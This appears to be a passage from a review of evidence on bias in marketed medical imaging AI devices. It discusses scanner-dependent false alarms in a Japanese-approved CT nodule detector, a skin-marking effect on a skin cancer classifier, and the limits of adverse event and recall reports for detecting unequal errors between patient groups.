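Walston and colleagues write that little public evidence exists to prove or disprove bias in marketed devices. Their review did not compare the results of the studies that reported subgroups, and even for tuberculosis products, they found too few adequately sized studies of any one product to combine. In one of the few direct tests of a marketed product, Winkler and colleagues found that violet ink on the skin changed the output of a skin cancer classifier with European approval.

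Of the three Japanese products with results by scanner, one, from Siemens, marks lung nodules on CT scans. It found 65% to 69% of nodules whatever the make of scanner, but raised 2.9 false alarms per patient on Siemens scanners, compared with 2.0 on GE, 1.5 on Philips and 1.3 on Canon. The other two read chest X-rays, and their sensitivity differed by about five or six percentage points between manufacturers. Those tests included only 88 and 67 abnormal cases, so chance could explain the differences.

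The gap in false alarms on CT is larger, and a model that relied on how a scanner's images look could produce it. But the 232 scans came from five US institutions and two public databases, so patients on different scanners may also have differed in other ways. Matching the patients, as Badgeley and colleagues did for hip fractures, could help separate the two explanations.

Safety reports are even less informative. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse events reported for 36 of the 691 devices they studied: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices, mostly because of software faults such as lost or flipped images. They recalled one for low sensitivity, but the study's examples include no mention of unequal errors between groups of patients.

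This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because people usually file a report after one visible failure, and unequal errors appear only when someone compares many patients. Lin and colleagues suggest using hospitals' electronic records to monitor devices automatically, which could make that comparison possible if the records also included the scanner and the patient's demographics.
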